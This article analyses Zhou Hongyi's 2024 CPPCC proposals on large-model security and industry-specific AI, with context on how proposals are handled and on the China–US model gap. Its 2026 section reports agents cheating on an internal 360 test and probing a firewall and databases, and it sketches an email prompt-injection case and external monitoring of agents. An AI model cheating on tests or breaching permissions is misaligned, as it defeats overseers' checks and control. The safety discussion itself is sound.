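# Zhou Hongyi's proposals on artificial intelligence at China's 2024 Two Sessions

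## Who Zhou Hongyi is and what a CPPCC proposal can do

In March 2024 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, submitted three policy proposals on artificial intelligence and digital security to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), of which he is a member. The CPPCC is China's top political advisory body and cannot pass laws. It brings together political parties, people outside any party, mass organisations and members from many trades and ethnic groups. Its National Committee meets in Beijing each March alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and the two meetings are together called the Two Sessions (两会). In 2024 the CPPCC met from 4 to 10 March and the NPC from 5 to 11 March, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2024年全国“两会”精神专题学习资料汇编* (2024), a study pack for the university's Party organisations.

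In one proposal, on the security of general-purpose large models (the broadly trained AI systems behind chatbots), Zhou wanted the state to draw up security standards, promote testing and support companies with expertise in both security and AI. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. In another, on "verticalization", he asked government bodies and state-owned companies to open up their operations to models adapted to one industry or task. The remaining proposal was about building public infrastructure for digital security services.

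*Xiaomi's Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals* (Lv, 2024), a report for the business news service Yicai, gives the count of three proposals. China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) lists their subjects, but its wording is loose enough that "industrial development" could be read as a fourth. It almost certainly belongs with verticalization, since Yu's *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of that year's AI proposals in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a single submission covering both.

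### Zhou and his company

Zhou, born in Hubei province in 1970, was among China's early internet entrepreneurs. In 1998 he founded 3721, a search business built on Chinese-language keywords, which Yahoo later bought for $120 million. He ran Yahoo's China operation for a time, then started 360 (also known as Qihoo 360) with Qi Xiangdong in 2005. The company became known for antivirus software and added a browser and a search engine. The US government put it on an export blacklist in 2020, and the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies in 2022. Rivalry with the United States, a theme of Zhou's speeches, therefore also affects his business.

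360 also builds AI models. In April 2024, a month after the session, 360 (2024) released 360Zhinao, a series of language models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The company also combines AI with its security business. At a forum in Tianjin in May 2025, Zhou argued for "using models to control models" and proposed using 360's own security model to do this, as Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025) reported. In June 2026 he presented an automated system for finding software vulnerabilities, which 360 described as China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos model.

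All this gives him a large commercial stake in the policies he was recommending. A stock-exchange filing of August 2024, 360 Security Technology's *关于控股股东解散清算相关事项暨股东权益变动的提示性公告* (2024), puts Zhou's control at 51.38% of the voting rights. He owned 5.24% of the shares directly and another 8.02% through a holding company, but he controlled the votes on the holding company's entire 46.14%. If the state were to favour firms with skills in both security and AI, 360 would be an obvious candidate, and Yu calls that part of the security proposal "perhaps" self-serving.

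Zhou was not alone in this. Qi, his former partner, now chairs another security company, Qi An Xin, and was a CPPCC member at the same session. He asked for special funds, discounted loans and research support for companies developing "AI + Security" products. Company founders at the Two Sessions tend to recommend what their companies make. That is a reason to examine the argument for each request closely, but it doesn't determine whether the request is a good one.

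Zhou had also been interested in digital security before 2024. In 2022, China Daily reported, he proposed an emergency-response system for digital security and a compulsory "collision test" in which smart cars would face simulated digital attacks before going on sale. He also wanted digital security to count as part of the country's new infrastructure, which seems to be an early version of his 2024 infrastructure proposal. In 2023, after ChatGPT became famous, he turned to large models and called for open-source projects and for cooperation between technology companies and scientific institutions, according to Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*.

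Zhou's 2025 proposals are easy to confuse with the 2024 ones because both deal with the security of large models, but their emphasis was different. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he asked regulators for flexibility and some tolerance of "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce.

### From submission to reply

A CPPCC proposal (提案) is a written suggestion that a member or a group, such as a political party, formally submits. According to CGTN (2025), China's state English-language broadcaster, each proposal must receive a reply, "whether adopted or not".

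Members submit proposals online. Nearly 2,000 of them submitted more than 5,000 in the year before the 2024 session, according to Zeng's March 2024 newspaper feature, *建诤言 出实招 聚共识*. The CPPCC tries to steer members beforehand by publishing suggested topics and holding briefings. It also revised its rules on proposals in November 2023, four months before Zhou's submission, to press members to do research first and submit fewer, better proposals.

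The CPPCC's Committee on Proposals then reviews the submissions and decides which to put on file. According to CGTN, members submitted 6,019 proposals in the year that began with the 2024 session and the committee filed 5,091, so about 15% were not filed as separate proposals. Some of those may have been duplicates, since the committee merges similar submissions. Part of the review happens quickly. According to a news page of the Shenzhen government, members were already asked to approve a report on the examination of new proposals at the closing meeting of the 2024 session.

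After the session ends, the CPPCC holds a meeting to assign the proposals for handling; the 2026 meeting took place on 30 March, the CPPCC National Committee (2026) reported. Departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, handled 4,525 CPPCC proposals in 2023, or 96.5% of the total, according to People's Daily (2024). One proposal can go to several departments at once, though the Committee on Proposals has been trying to reduce this, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026). A proposal on large-model security could plausibly have gone to the internet regulator, the industry ministry, or both.

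The department that receives a proposal must consult the member who wrote it before replying. A small group of "key proposals" gets more attention. The CPPCC's leadership chose 72 key topics in 2023, and senior members led the follow-up on 31 of them.

A reply from a lower level of government gives an idea of the responses members receive. In 2025 Shanghai's Pudong district answered a proposal from its local federation of industry and commerce on speeding up the development of large models. The reply, Pudong New Area Science, Technology and Economy Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (2025), is marked "resolved or adopted". In it, the commission thanks the federation, lists the other district offices it consulted, and describes computing centres that Pudong was already building. "Adopted" can therefore mean that the government agrees with a suggestion because it is already doing something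 similar.

### What force a proposal has

A CPPCC proposal has no legal force. A ministry has to answer it but is free to turn it down, and no company has to change anything because of it.

NPC deputies have a stronger instrument, the bill (议案), with which they can request a new law or an amendment to an existing one. Special committees of the legislature deliberate on these bills. One committee handled 37 in 2023, of which 23 requested new laws and 14 requested amendments, according to the National People's Congress' *代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2023). When the committee reported, 32 of the 37 concerned laws that were on the legislature's plans. Zhou, as a CPPCC member, could not submit a bill.

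English-language coverage blurs the distinction between NPC bills and CPPCC proposals. Xinhua's *China's top legislature addresses all 271 proposals from NPC deputies* (2024) uses "proposals" to mean bills. A CPPCC proposal is closer to what Xinhua calls a "suggestion" from an NPC deputy. Deputies made 8,314 suggestions at the 2023 session, and 204 organisations dealt with them and sent feedback.

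The State Council or a ministry issues regulations, and companies must comply with them. Zhou's requests would bind AI developers only if such a body wrote them into a rule of its own. He could hope to persuade officials, and the publicity around the Two Sessions probably helps. Yu is blunt about the limited legislative power of the NPC and CPPCC, but still sees their meetings as a chance for people outside the Party-state to take part in lawmaking.

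It is hard to measure how much proposals influence officials. CGTN reported that departments had "handled" 99.9% of filed proposals by March 2025, but since every proposal is due a reply, this mostly shows that officials respond. A People's Daily release has more informative figures. In 2023, government departments handled 12,480 suggestions and proposals and issued over 2,000 policy measures based on some 4,700 of them, which would be a success rate of nearly 40%. However, this is the government's own count, it combines NPC suggestions with CPPCC proposals, and it doesn't show how many of the measures officials would have taken anyway.

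The success stories that Zeng collected have the same ambiguity. Shi Guilu, a businessman, proposed a law on barrier-free facilities, and the legislature passed one in June 2023. But when an official from the legislature's staff contacted him about the proposal, the official explained the work they had been doing on such a law in recent years. Zhong Zhangdui, a railway communications professor, has a better claim to have influenced policy. He asked for dedicated radio frequencies for a 5G railway network, the CPPCC made his a key proposal, and in September 2023 the industry ministry approved frequencies for trials. By then he had been calling for railway modernisation for years, and trial frequencies are only part of what he wanted.

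Persistence seems to matter a good deal. Zhai Meiqing, who runs a charitable foundation, had raised the mental health of rural children three times by 2023. The health authorities sent her a detailed reply, and that November five departments published guidance on psychological care for children in difficulty. Zhai welcomed the guidance but saw a "last mile" problem in delivering it, and planned to submit another proposal.

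The CPPCC also gives official recognition to outstanding proposals. In January 2026 the CPPCC National Committee (2026) announced its 100 outstanding, or "good", proposals of 2025. A reposted copy of the list includes one by Zhou on the security of data flows, which he made after his three 2024 proposals. The committee selects around 2% of the proposals on file each year, based on their quality and the recommendations of the departments that handled them, so inclusion suggests that officials thought well of Zhou's work but doesn't show that they acted on it.

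### The missing texts

Neither the official Chinese titles of the three 2024 proposals nor any ministry's reply to them appears to be public, so the public record does not show which departments received the proposals or what those departments thought of them.

Yu reports that the texts of CPPCC proposals are not available to the public and that outsiders depend on Chinese media coverage. But the CPPCC National Committee has published summaries of selected proposals, and in 2025 it published a book of selected proposals from the current five-year term with the responses to them. The book's announcement doesn't list its contents, so it could conceivably include one of Zhou's proposals.

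The remaining sources are press summaries and company material, which overlap. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2024) set out the security proposal, with Zhou's reasons as well as his requests, in *全国两会代表委员热议新质生产力*, a Chinese-language trade newspaper article. Yu gives English versions of several points from the industry proposal. 360 posted *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访* on its own forum, but the post consists largely of extracts from interviews Zhou gave to three news outlets and adds no independent evidence about the proposals' texts.

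Interviews are also difficult to use because Zhou told reporters a great deal that may not have been in any proposal. Most of China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024), for example, is Zhou talking on the sidelines of the session about OpenAI's video generator Sora, the American lead in AI and the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI. Only two sentences describe his formal proposals, which were that the country should regulate AI security issues, and that it should draft standards for large models and evaluate them to prevent misuse.

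## What he asked for on the security of large models

Zhou told Xu, Ji and colleagues that China's large-model companies did not understand the problems that AI raises in content, data and network security and in ethics, and that few security companies could do serious research on large models. He said this had made security the industry's weak link, and he wanted the state to help fix it.

### Three kinds of risk

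Zhou sorted the risks into technical, content and human security. English translations of these labels differ, and the definitions here follow Yu's, which are the fullest.

Technical security covers problems in the model technology itself, including networks, data and model output. Zhou gave an example a year later, in Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025). If an organisation feeds critical documents into the knowledge base behind an AI system, the system could disclose them to someone who has no right to see them.

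Content security is mostly about people misusing models. Cui (2024) reports in *Adviser urges focus on AI security* that Zhou warned that "deepfakes", realistic fake audio or video, would make fraud more targeted and could even help sabotage a country's political system. Such fraud was already happening. In February 2024, a month before the session, Hong Kong police described a case in which criminals impersonated a company's chief financial officer on a video call and persuaded an employee to transfer HK$200 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with headquarters, China Daily reported.

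Human security concerns whether people can keep control of very capable AI. In TMTPost's October 2026 interview *周鸿祎谈AI*, Zhou gives a hypothetical example in which a country asks an AI to solve global warming, and its reasoning leads it to treat humanity as one of the variables.

These categories overlap a good deal. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a company's AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) follows it and stops a production line. The weakness is technical, the use is malicious, and the agent is no longer under its owner's control. Deepfakes are also hard to place, since they are both generated output and a form of misuse.

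One problem is that Zhou's scheme mixes the source of a risk with its severity. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft report from Tsinghua University, classifies severity (threats to human survival or ordinary risks) separately from source (risks in the AI system itself or risks that the system enables). Mixing the two does little harm in a speech but would matter more in a standard, because somebody has to decide whether the developer, the operator or the user is responsible for preventing a given failure.

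### What the state and the companies would do

Zhou wanted the state to draw up a system of security standards for general-purpose models. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, would most likely draft them. Developers would then have a common checklist, and a ministry buying a model could write the standards into its contract. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, though, so a reluctant developer would probably comply only if a regulator required it for something the developer needed, such as permission to launch.

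He also wanted security evaluations, to stop people from misusing or exploiting the models. According to Xu and colleagues, he asked the state to "promote" (推动) these, which is weaker than making them compulsory. Reporters recorded no pass mark, named tester or penalty for a model that fails. Whether an evaluation changes anything depends largely on those details, because a company that writes and marks its own test can pass without learning much.

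According to Yu, Zhou said it was "no longer viable" for companies to treat security modules as "external add-ons". A typical add-on is a filter that screens what users type and what the model answers. It leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who gets past the filter, or who downloads an open model and runs it without one, can access whatever the model learned in training. Developers would bear most of the cost of building security in, which would mean, for example, vetting the training data, testing for dangerous behaviour during training and delaying a release when the results are bad.

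This seems to conflict with another request in Xu and colleagues' account, that general-purpose models should connect to security services (接入安全服务), because a service that a developer plugs in sounds a lot like an add-on. Perhaps Zhou meant services that a security firm provides throughout development. The two requests would then be consistent, but the security firm would become a permanent partner in building the model.

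Zhou's remaining request was for government departments to support companies with both "security and AI" capabilities. They would do this through special policies and through 揭榜挂帅, an open competition for the job of solving a problem published by a government body. In Yu's account, government bodies and state-owned enterprises would also work with these companies to protect national security. The chosen companies would presumably gain money, customers or both.

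### The infrastructure proposal

Very little is known about Zhou's separate proposal on "digital security public service infrastructure", which China Daily names but does not describe. China Daily said his 2022 request on the same theme aimed to "mobilize all social forces", which does little to clarify the 2024 proposal.

A better clue is 360's own business, which its 2024 annual report describes as including public service platforms for digital security, set up with governments in more than 20 large and medium-sized cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. In the report, 360 also criticises the security industry's habit of "selling boxes" (卖盒子) as wasteful and imprecise, and argues for selling security as an online service.

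If the proposal followed that model, a city would provide or commission a shared service that detects attacks and helps local organisations respond. Small firms that can't afford their own security staff would gain the most. This is an inference from what 360 sells, and Zhou may have asked for something different.

### How much of this was new

Zhou asked for less on the security of large models than readers of the press coverage might think. In July 2023 the internet regulator and six other government bodies had issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. The measures required companies offering the public a service that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for widely agreed standards and for AI that is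 more secure, reliable, controllable and fair.

The closest precedent for Zhou's proposal was TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services, dated 29 February 2024, four days before the CPPCC session opened. They cover training data, the model, protective measures and security assessment. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

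TC260's instructions to providers already partly covered the idea of building security in. They told providers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample was illegal or harmful, and to treat the security of the output as a main measure of quality during training. TC260 also told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. This comes close to Zhou's "human security", but TC260 set no test for these risks.

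Zhou's requests could still have filled gaps in the existing rules. TC260's text was a technical document, a step below a national standard. The 2023 measures also exempted organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A state-owned company running a model on its own internal data could therefore fall outside them, although a leak or a hijacked agent there might do serious damage. Zhou's standards and evaluations would have extended the rules if he meant them to cover such internal systems, but the press summaries don't make clear whether he did.

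In September 2024 TC260 released the broader *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which sets out principles and safety guidelines and applies mainly to the private sector. A second version in September 2025 focused more on preventing loss of control. In April 2025 China turned the basic requirements for generative AI services into a national standard, which took effect that November. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a provision on AI that includes risk monitoring and security supervision.

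The filing system also grew. According to 360's annual report, by the end of March 2025 companies had filed 346 generative AI services with the national regulator, and local regulators had registered another 159 applications that use models already on file.

China did get a national standard and routine assessments, but neither is evidence that Zhou influenced policy. TC260 had published the text behind the standard before the 2024 Two Sessions began, and regulators were already requiring assessments in 2023.

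His more commercial requests have no counterpart in the 2023 measures or in TC260's requirements. Both put the duties on the company that offers the service. TC260 lets that company assess itself or hire an outside assessor, and doesn't require it to connect its model to a security firm's services. Neither document gives special status to firms with both kinds of skill. Zhou also recommended a competition format that the industry ministry had used for AI projects since 2018.

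### Who would benefit

The obvious objection is that Zhou described his own company, 360, and asked the state to support it. His wording makes this hard to dismiss. He wanted help for firms "possessing both" (兼具) security and AI capabilities, and 360's half-year report that August used the same Chinese verb to describe the company as a technology firm "possessing both" AI and digital-security capabilities. Support would also have helped 360 financially. Its revenue from security and other business fell by 27% in 2024, to about 1.29 billion yuan, and it attributed part of its overall decline to customers signing off fewer security projects.

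360 also helps to develop tests for large models. Its annual report lists it as joint leader of a national research group on benchmarks for them. In November 2024 Zhou became a chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee, whose work includes standards. Ren and Yang (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎*, note that he was the only entrepreneur among the chairs. Companies everywhere help to write technical standards, often because they employ the people who understand the subject, but a firm that helps to design the tests, sells security products and asks for state support can benefit from the same policy in several ways.

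Zhou's diagnosis could still be right even though it suits him. Somebody who knows how to attack a network may not know how training data shapes a model, and a machine-learning researcher may never have dealt with a determined attacker. If few firms have both kinds of expertise, a government that wants secure models has good reason to pay those that do. An open competition is a reasonable way to do so, since other companies can enter it. In China Daily's version, Zhou wanted the government to encourage enterprises to improve both sets of skills, which would help firms that don't yet have them.

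How convincing this is depends on the terms of the competition. If it rewards measured results, such as finding dangerous flaws that other teams missed, a university laboratory or a model developer with a good security team could compete. If it admits only companies with an established business in both fields, it would mostly protect 360 and a few others. In TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026), Zhou warned that large-model companies would mercilessly wipe out traditional security vendors. If he is right, the model companies have been acquiring the skills he found missing in 2024, which weakens the case for supporting a special category of firm.

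The objection is much weaker against standards and evaluations, because 360 builds general-purpose models itself and would have to meet the requirements too.

Qi Xiangdong, Zhou's former partner and now his rival, asked more openly for money. He wanted the state to fund "AI + Security" products and to promote their use across industries, the way it had supported electric and other new-energy vehicles. He also wanted joint research projects and more people trained in both AI and security. According to Yu, he argued that AI would worsen cyberattacks and military threats and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

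Zhou's proposal was mainly about making AI models secure, while Qi's products would largely use AI to defend other systems. Qi's request is also easier to criticise as industrial policy, because subsidies for buyers and sellers can create a market for products that don't work very well. Zhou also asked for support, but he paired his request with standards and tests that could expose a bad product.

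Their positions have since moved closer together. Qi made another proposal on AI security in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). In March 2026 he told China Electronics News (2026) that companies should embed security throughout the life of an AI application and use AI to fight AI. Zhou has made both points. Agreement between competitors is some evidence that the technical argument is sound, though it is weaker evidence here because the two sell similar products.

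### From tolerating errors to expecting loss of control

By the 2025 session, Zhou was worried that regulators would be too strict. He asked them to give companies time to correct ordinary mistakes caused by hallucinations, so that more firms could repeat the success of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. He told Global Times that hallucination was an inherent trait of AI and that a model without it "wouldn't be intelligent". The same tendency to make unexpected connections could help researchers imagine new drug molecules. Where accuracy mattered, developers could check a model's output against specialist databases and current information online.

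This doesn't contradict the 2024 proposal outright. A regulator could tolerate a wrong date in a chatbot's answer and still require tests for data leaks. But Zhou also said that hallucinations could become a security risk in policymaking, legal interpretation and business decisions, so the standards he had requested a year earlier would need to distinguish tolerable errors from dangerous ones.

He again asked for state support, this time for "leading enterprises" with "security plus AI" products, which sounds narrower than his earlier request. He recommended "using AI to secure AI", with specialised security models protecting the underlying model, the knowledge base and the agents connected to them. China Daily reported that since the previous summer 360 had been offering its own security model free to customers who bought its standard products.

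In 2026 he shifted his attention to agents. At a forum in Tianjin in September, he called for controls that let people audit an agent, intervene in its work and block it, according to Yicai's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026). Later that month he listed AI breaking through human rules and permissions as one of three new threats, according to company publicity carried in Caijing's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛 提出“以模治模”AI安全治理新路径* (2026). In the October interview he called loss of control over AI certain and unavoidable.

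Part of Zhou's argument concerned how much damage AI could do. He said that models had become agents that could operate real systems, and that AI could find software vulnerabilities faster and better than people could. Developers could also pack a skilled hacker's experience into an agent and copy it a thousand times. Zhou added that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could follow, but conceded that no mature method for such self-improvement existed yet.

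The other part is Zhou's explanation of why agents would misbehave. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, and he thinks this inclines every current model to reach its goal by any means. He also thinks the moral training that developers add afterwards stops working when the goal is strong enough. He described an internal 360 test in which an agent cheated by using answers it found elsewhere on the disk. When the company let an agent program called OpenClaw onto its internal network, some agents probed the firewall and others tried to manipulate databases.

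These cases show agents breaking rules in pursuit of a task, which supports a more modest claim than the word "inevitable" suggests. With huge numbers of agents at work, even a low rate of such behaviour makes some incidents practically certain, and in that sense Zhou is probably right. The cases don't show that people will lose control of AI altogether, and he doesn't quite claim this. He said that the consequences today would probably not be very severe, and that the harm from losing control depends on how powerful the system is. He also suspected American AI companies of exaggerating their own incidents, partly for publicity and partly to encourage regulation that would hold back latecomers.

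The 2024 requests would only partly address this risk. Evaluations could help if testers gave an agent tools, put it in a realistic but isolated environment and examined how it reached its goal. A set of test questions for chatbots would miss most of that. Standards could require companies to limit an agent's permissions and keep a way to stop it, but press accounts of the 2024 proposal mention neither measure. State support might fund research on control if officials chose that problem for a competition. A shared security service for cities could help contain an attack by agents, but would do little to keep an organisation's own agents within their limits.

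Zhou's request to build security into development seems the most relevant, since he traces the misbehaviour to training. A developer could, for instance, stop rewarding an agent that reaches the right answer by cheating. In 2026, however, Zhou relied mainly on safeguards outside the agent. Other AI systems would watch it, and people could halt it or shut down its isolated workspace. He had dismissed external add-ons in 2024 but was now recommending a much more powerful one. Using both approaches makes sense, because training can fail and an independent check may catch the failure. But if every current model tends to pursue its goals by any means, the AI systems watching the agent have the same flaw, and someone would have to test them and restrict their permissions too.

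## What he asked for on developing large models and using them in industry

Zhou's proposal on industry was based on where he thought China could compete with the United States. In an interview with China Youth Daily, which 360 Security Technology reposted, he said Chinese companies should keep trying to catch up on general-purpose models but also find ways to combine large models with ordinary businesses, above all manufacturers. He expected China's advantage to come from these specialized, or vertical, models.

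His reasons had more to do with China's economy than its technology. He said China has the world's most complete industrial chain, the widest range of industries and the most opportunities to use models in business. A developer with access to thousands of factories can presumably find out sooner which uses are worthwhile, and factories hold records that American companies cannot collect from the public internet.

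He also thought general models were poor at specific jobs. He said in China Daily's *Two sessions stress tech lead, focus on future* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "knows everything, yet is not specialized". He said a model trained on a company's own data and connected to the company's tools would have unique knowledge and "even hands and feet". He believed Chinese models of this kind could surpass GPT-4 in some fields.

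Zhou was already recommending vertical models in June 2023, when he said public ones lacked industry knowledge, put data at risk, produced untrustworthy content and were hard to keep within a budget (China Daily, 2023). In March 2024 he called 2024 the "year of application" for Chinese AI. A year later, in *2025 a crucial year for AI applications*, Zhou (2025) described 2025 in much the same way and credited DeepSeek's cheap, open models. Adoption was probably slower than he had hoped, though his slogans were not precise forecasts.

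### The three requests, in an invented factory

Yu lists three requests in the proposal. Because they are abstract, this section illustrates them with an invented example, a state-owned factory that makes industrial pumps.

Zhou's first proposal was that government bodies and state-owned enterprises take the lead in opening up their operations to AI, through "small incisions with deep penetration" (小切口、大纵深). They should start with a narrow task and carry it through to the end. A pump factory, for example, would pick one problem, such as working out why some pumps fail their vibration test, rather than ask a developer for an AI that runs the plant. The developer would study the records, talk to the mechanics and try a model on real failures. If the model proved useless, the factory would have lost little.

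The second request was for companies to manage their knowledge properly and turn their data platforms into knowledge platforms before customizing a model. The pump factory, for example, might have data from ten years of vibration readings and thousands of repair tickets, many of which say only "replaced bearing". The knowledge needed to interpret the data is in the head of the mechanic, who knows that a certain pattern of vibration means a worn bearing in one type of pump and a badly fitted shaft in another. Someone has to write this down, link it to the readings and throw out the obsolete manuals before the developer trains a model on the material.

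Finally, companies should connect the models to their existing digital systems and business processes. In the factory, the model would receive the vibration readings directly, suggest a cause, check whether the part is in stock and draft a repair order for a supervisor to approve. Without these connections, a mechanic would have to copy readings into a chatbot and type its answer into another program, and might soon stop using it.

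The order of the requests makes sense, because a model trained on bad records will learn their mistakes. But the knowledge work is slow and expensive, and the company has to pay for it before it knows whether the model will be any good. Yu's account mentions encouragement and guidance for companies, but no money. The last step has the biggest benefit but also the most risk, because a wrong answer can now lead to a wrong repair.

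Factories may be a harder place to start than Zhou's enthusiasm suggests. In a Bank of China research report, *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, Xu Tianyi (2025) argues that AI spreads fastest where the work is simple and mistakes are tolerable, as in programming. Xu classes industrial production as fairly simple work with a low tolerance for error, and says that industry-specific uses in general spread slowly.

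### How large a model needs to be

According to Lv, Zhou said in his proposals that some vertical fields do not need models with more than 100 billion parameters, and that over 10 billion would be enough. That November, he told Ren and Yang that a developer could take a general model with ten billion or even a few billion parameters and train it further on data from the relevant field.

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so the memory needed for the parameters alone is easy to calculate:

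- 10 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 20 billion bytes, or 20 GB
- 100 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 200 billion bytes, or 200 GB

One AI chip with 80 GB of memory, a common size in data centres in 2024, can hold the smaller model with memory left over, while the larger model needs at least three chips. The smaller model also needs less calculation. A conventional model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the smaller model needs about 20 billion operations per token and the larger one about 200 billion. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the difference in calculation but not in memory.

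The pump factory could therefore run the smaller model on a single machine of its own, and its data would never have to leave the building. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said in the same China Daily article that China was still clearly behind in computing power, cloud servers and chips, which directly determine how deeply companies can apply AI. Zhou's approach partly addressed this problem, because the shortage matters less if small models are good enough.

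Zhou was right that a specialized model saves money on a single job, but the saving shrinks as the number of jobs grows. He told Ren and Yang that companies should use one specialized model for each specialized problem, but ten separate models with 10 billion parameters each take up the same 200 GB as the large model. Developers can avoid some of this duplication by having several tasks share a base model. The calculation also leaves out data preparation, which could easily cost the pump factory more than the chips.

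There is little recent evidence on whether the small model is good enough. Xu Tianyi argues that general models do better at everyday tasks such as summarizing and conversation but are relatively weak in specialist fields, and recommends adapting them with industry data. This supports specialization but has little bearing on size, because the Bank of China report doesn't compare a small specialized model with a large general one on the same task.

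Chinese officials have also endorsed small models. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan the industry ministry issued with seven other government bodies, calls for small models for niche industrial settings and for work on combining them with large ones. The ministry also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models by 2027. The plan contains no test results that would support Zhou's figures.

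Zhou's claim seems plausible for a narrow, repetitive task with many past examples, like the common pump failures. It is more doubtful for rare faults or problems that take several steps of reasoning, where a large model's broader knowledge may help. A specialized model that beats the best general model one year may also lose to a newer general model the next. Zhou said only that small models were sufficient in "some" fields, which is cautious but hard to test.

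It also suited his business, because 360's own models, called 360Zhinao, were small. He told Ren and Yang that by November, government offices, police forces and industrial companies were using the models 360 made for organizations.

### Liu Qingfeng's case for general AI

According to Yu, most delegates who discussed AI in 2024 agreed with Zhou that China's advantage was in applications. Liu Qingfeng was an exception. He chairs iFlytek, a partly state-owned company best known for voice recognition, and was a deputy to the NPC. He wanted a national plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as saying China must "concentrate national resources" on the "main battlefield" of large language models.

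Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reported that Liu proposed nine measures, including special projects on computing power, data and algorithms over the following five years. He reasoned that applications depend on the general model underneath, and regarded Sora and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 as specific uses of the foundation that GPT-4 provided. On this view, a country with a weaker foundation will also have weaker applications.

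Zhou's proposals had a good deal in common with Liu's. Zhou wanted China to keep working on general models, and Liu wanted policies to promote the use of large models in manufacturing. Liu's company, iFlytek, had been releasing models for particular industries, including finance and cars, since October 2023.

Zhou and Liu disagreed about what should come first when chips, money and researchers are scarce. The answer depends partly on how far specialist data can make up for a weaker general model, which probably varies from task to task. If it can almost fully compensate, a pump factory needs a decent base model and excellent records, and China can lead in industry without leading in AI research. If general ability matters more, an industry-specific model could lose its advantage whenever an American laboratory releases something better. Each man's priority also matched what his company sold.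 Liu's company, iFlytek, was training a general model on Chinese-made computing hardware and was a natural candidate for the support he wanted.

### The forecast about GPT-4

Zhou told Cui that it was difficult for China to surpass GPT-4 for now, but that "the gap can be bridged within one to two years". He said Chinese companies learn quickly once the technical direction is clear, especially when others release open-source projects. He considered the gap smaller than China's gap in chipmaking lithography machines, because AI models are fundamentally software.

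Liu gave a similar estimate. He told Chen and Zhang (2024), in *中美人工智能发展各有什么优势?*, that iFlytek's model would reach GPT-4's level within six months, but that the release of GPT-5 could widen the gap to more than a year. He said China might then catch up in one to two years if it organized its computing power, data and training properly. Zeng Yi, head of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, was more pessimistic, telling a CPPCC meeting that the difference was "still huge", according to South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024).

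If Zhou meant GPT-4 as it stood in March 2024, he was right, and early. In February 2025, eleven months later, DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American system, which was well ahead of the original GPT-4. Business Today (2026) reports this, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

He also told China Daily that the gap between the two countries could close in the same period. The evidence for this is mixed. Stanford's researchers concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", but they still put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, two years after Zhou's forecast. In May 2023 the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

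The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found instead that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Stanford's researchers had written that the two countries "traded the lead multiple times", presumably because they rank models differently from Epoch AI. The two groups' estimates of the gap are closer than they may seem, because when models improve this quickly, a difference of a few percent can represent several months of progress.

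As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. According to Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. On 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

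Zhou's comparison with lithography holds up fairly well. Chinese developers caught up quickly on the software, but hardware is still a problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Very large models, which Zhou had thought unnecessary for some industries, also contributed a lot to the catching up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5,600 GB at two bytes each. This supports Liu's emphasis on general models. It also helps Zhou's strategy, because a Chinese factory can now adapt a much better base model than it could in 2024.

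### The AI+ initiative

On 5 March 2024, the day Lv reported Zhou's proposals, the government announced a programme with similar aims in part of a sentence in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy. According to Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), China would "launch an AI Plus initiative", step up research on AI and its application, and build internationally competitive digital industry clusters. The surrounding passages were about using digital technology to transform traditional industries, particularly manufacturing.

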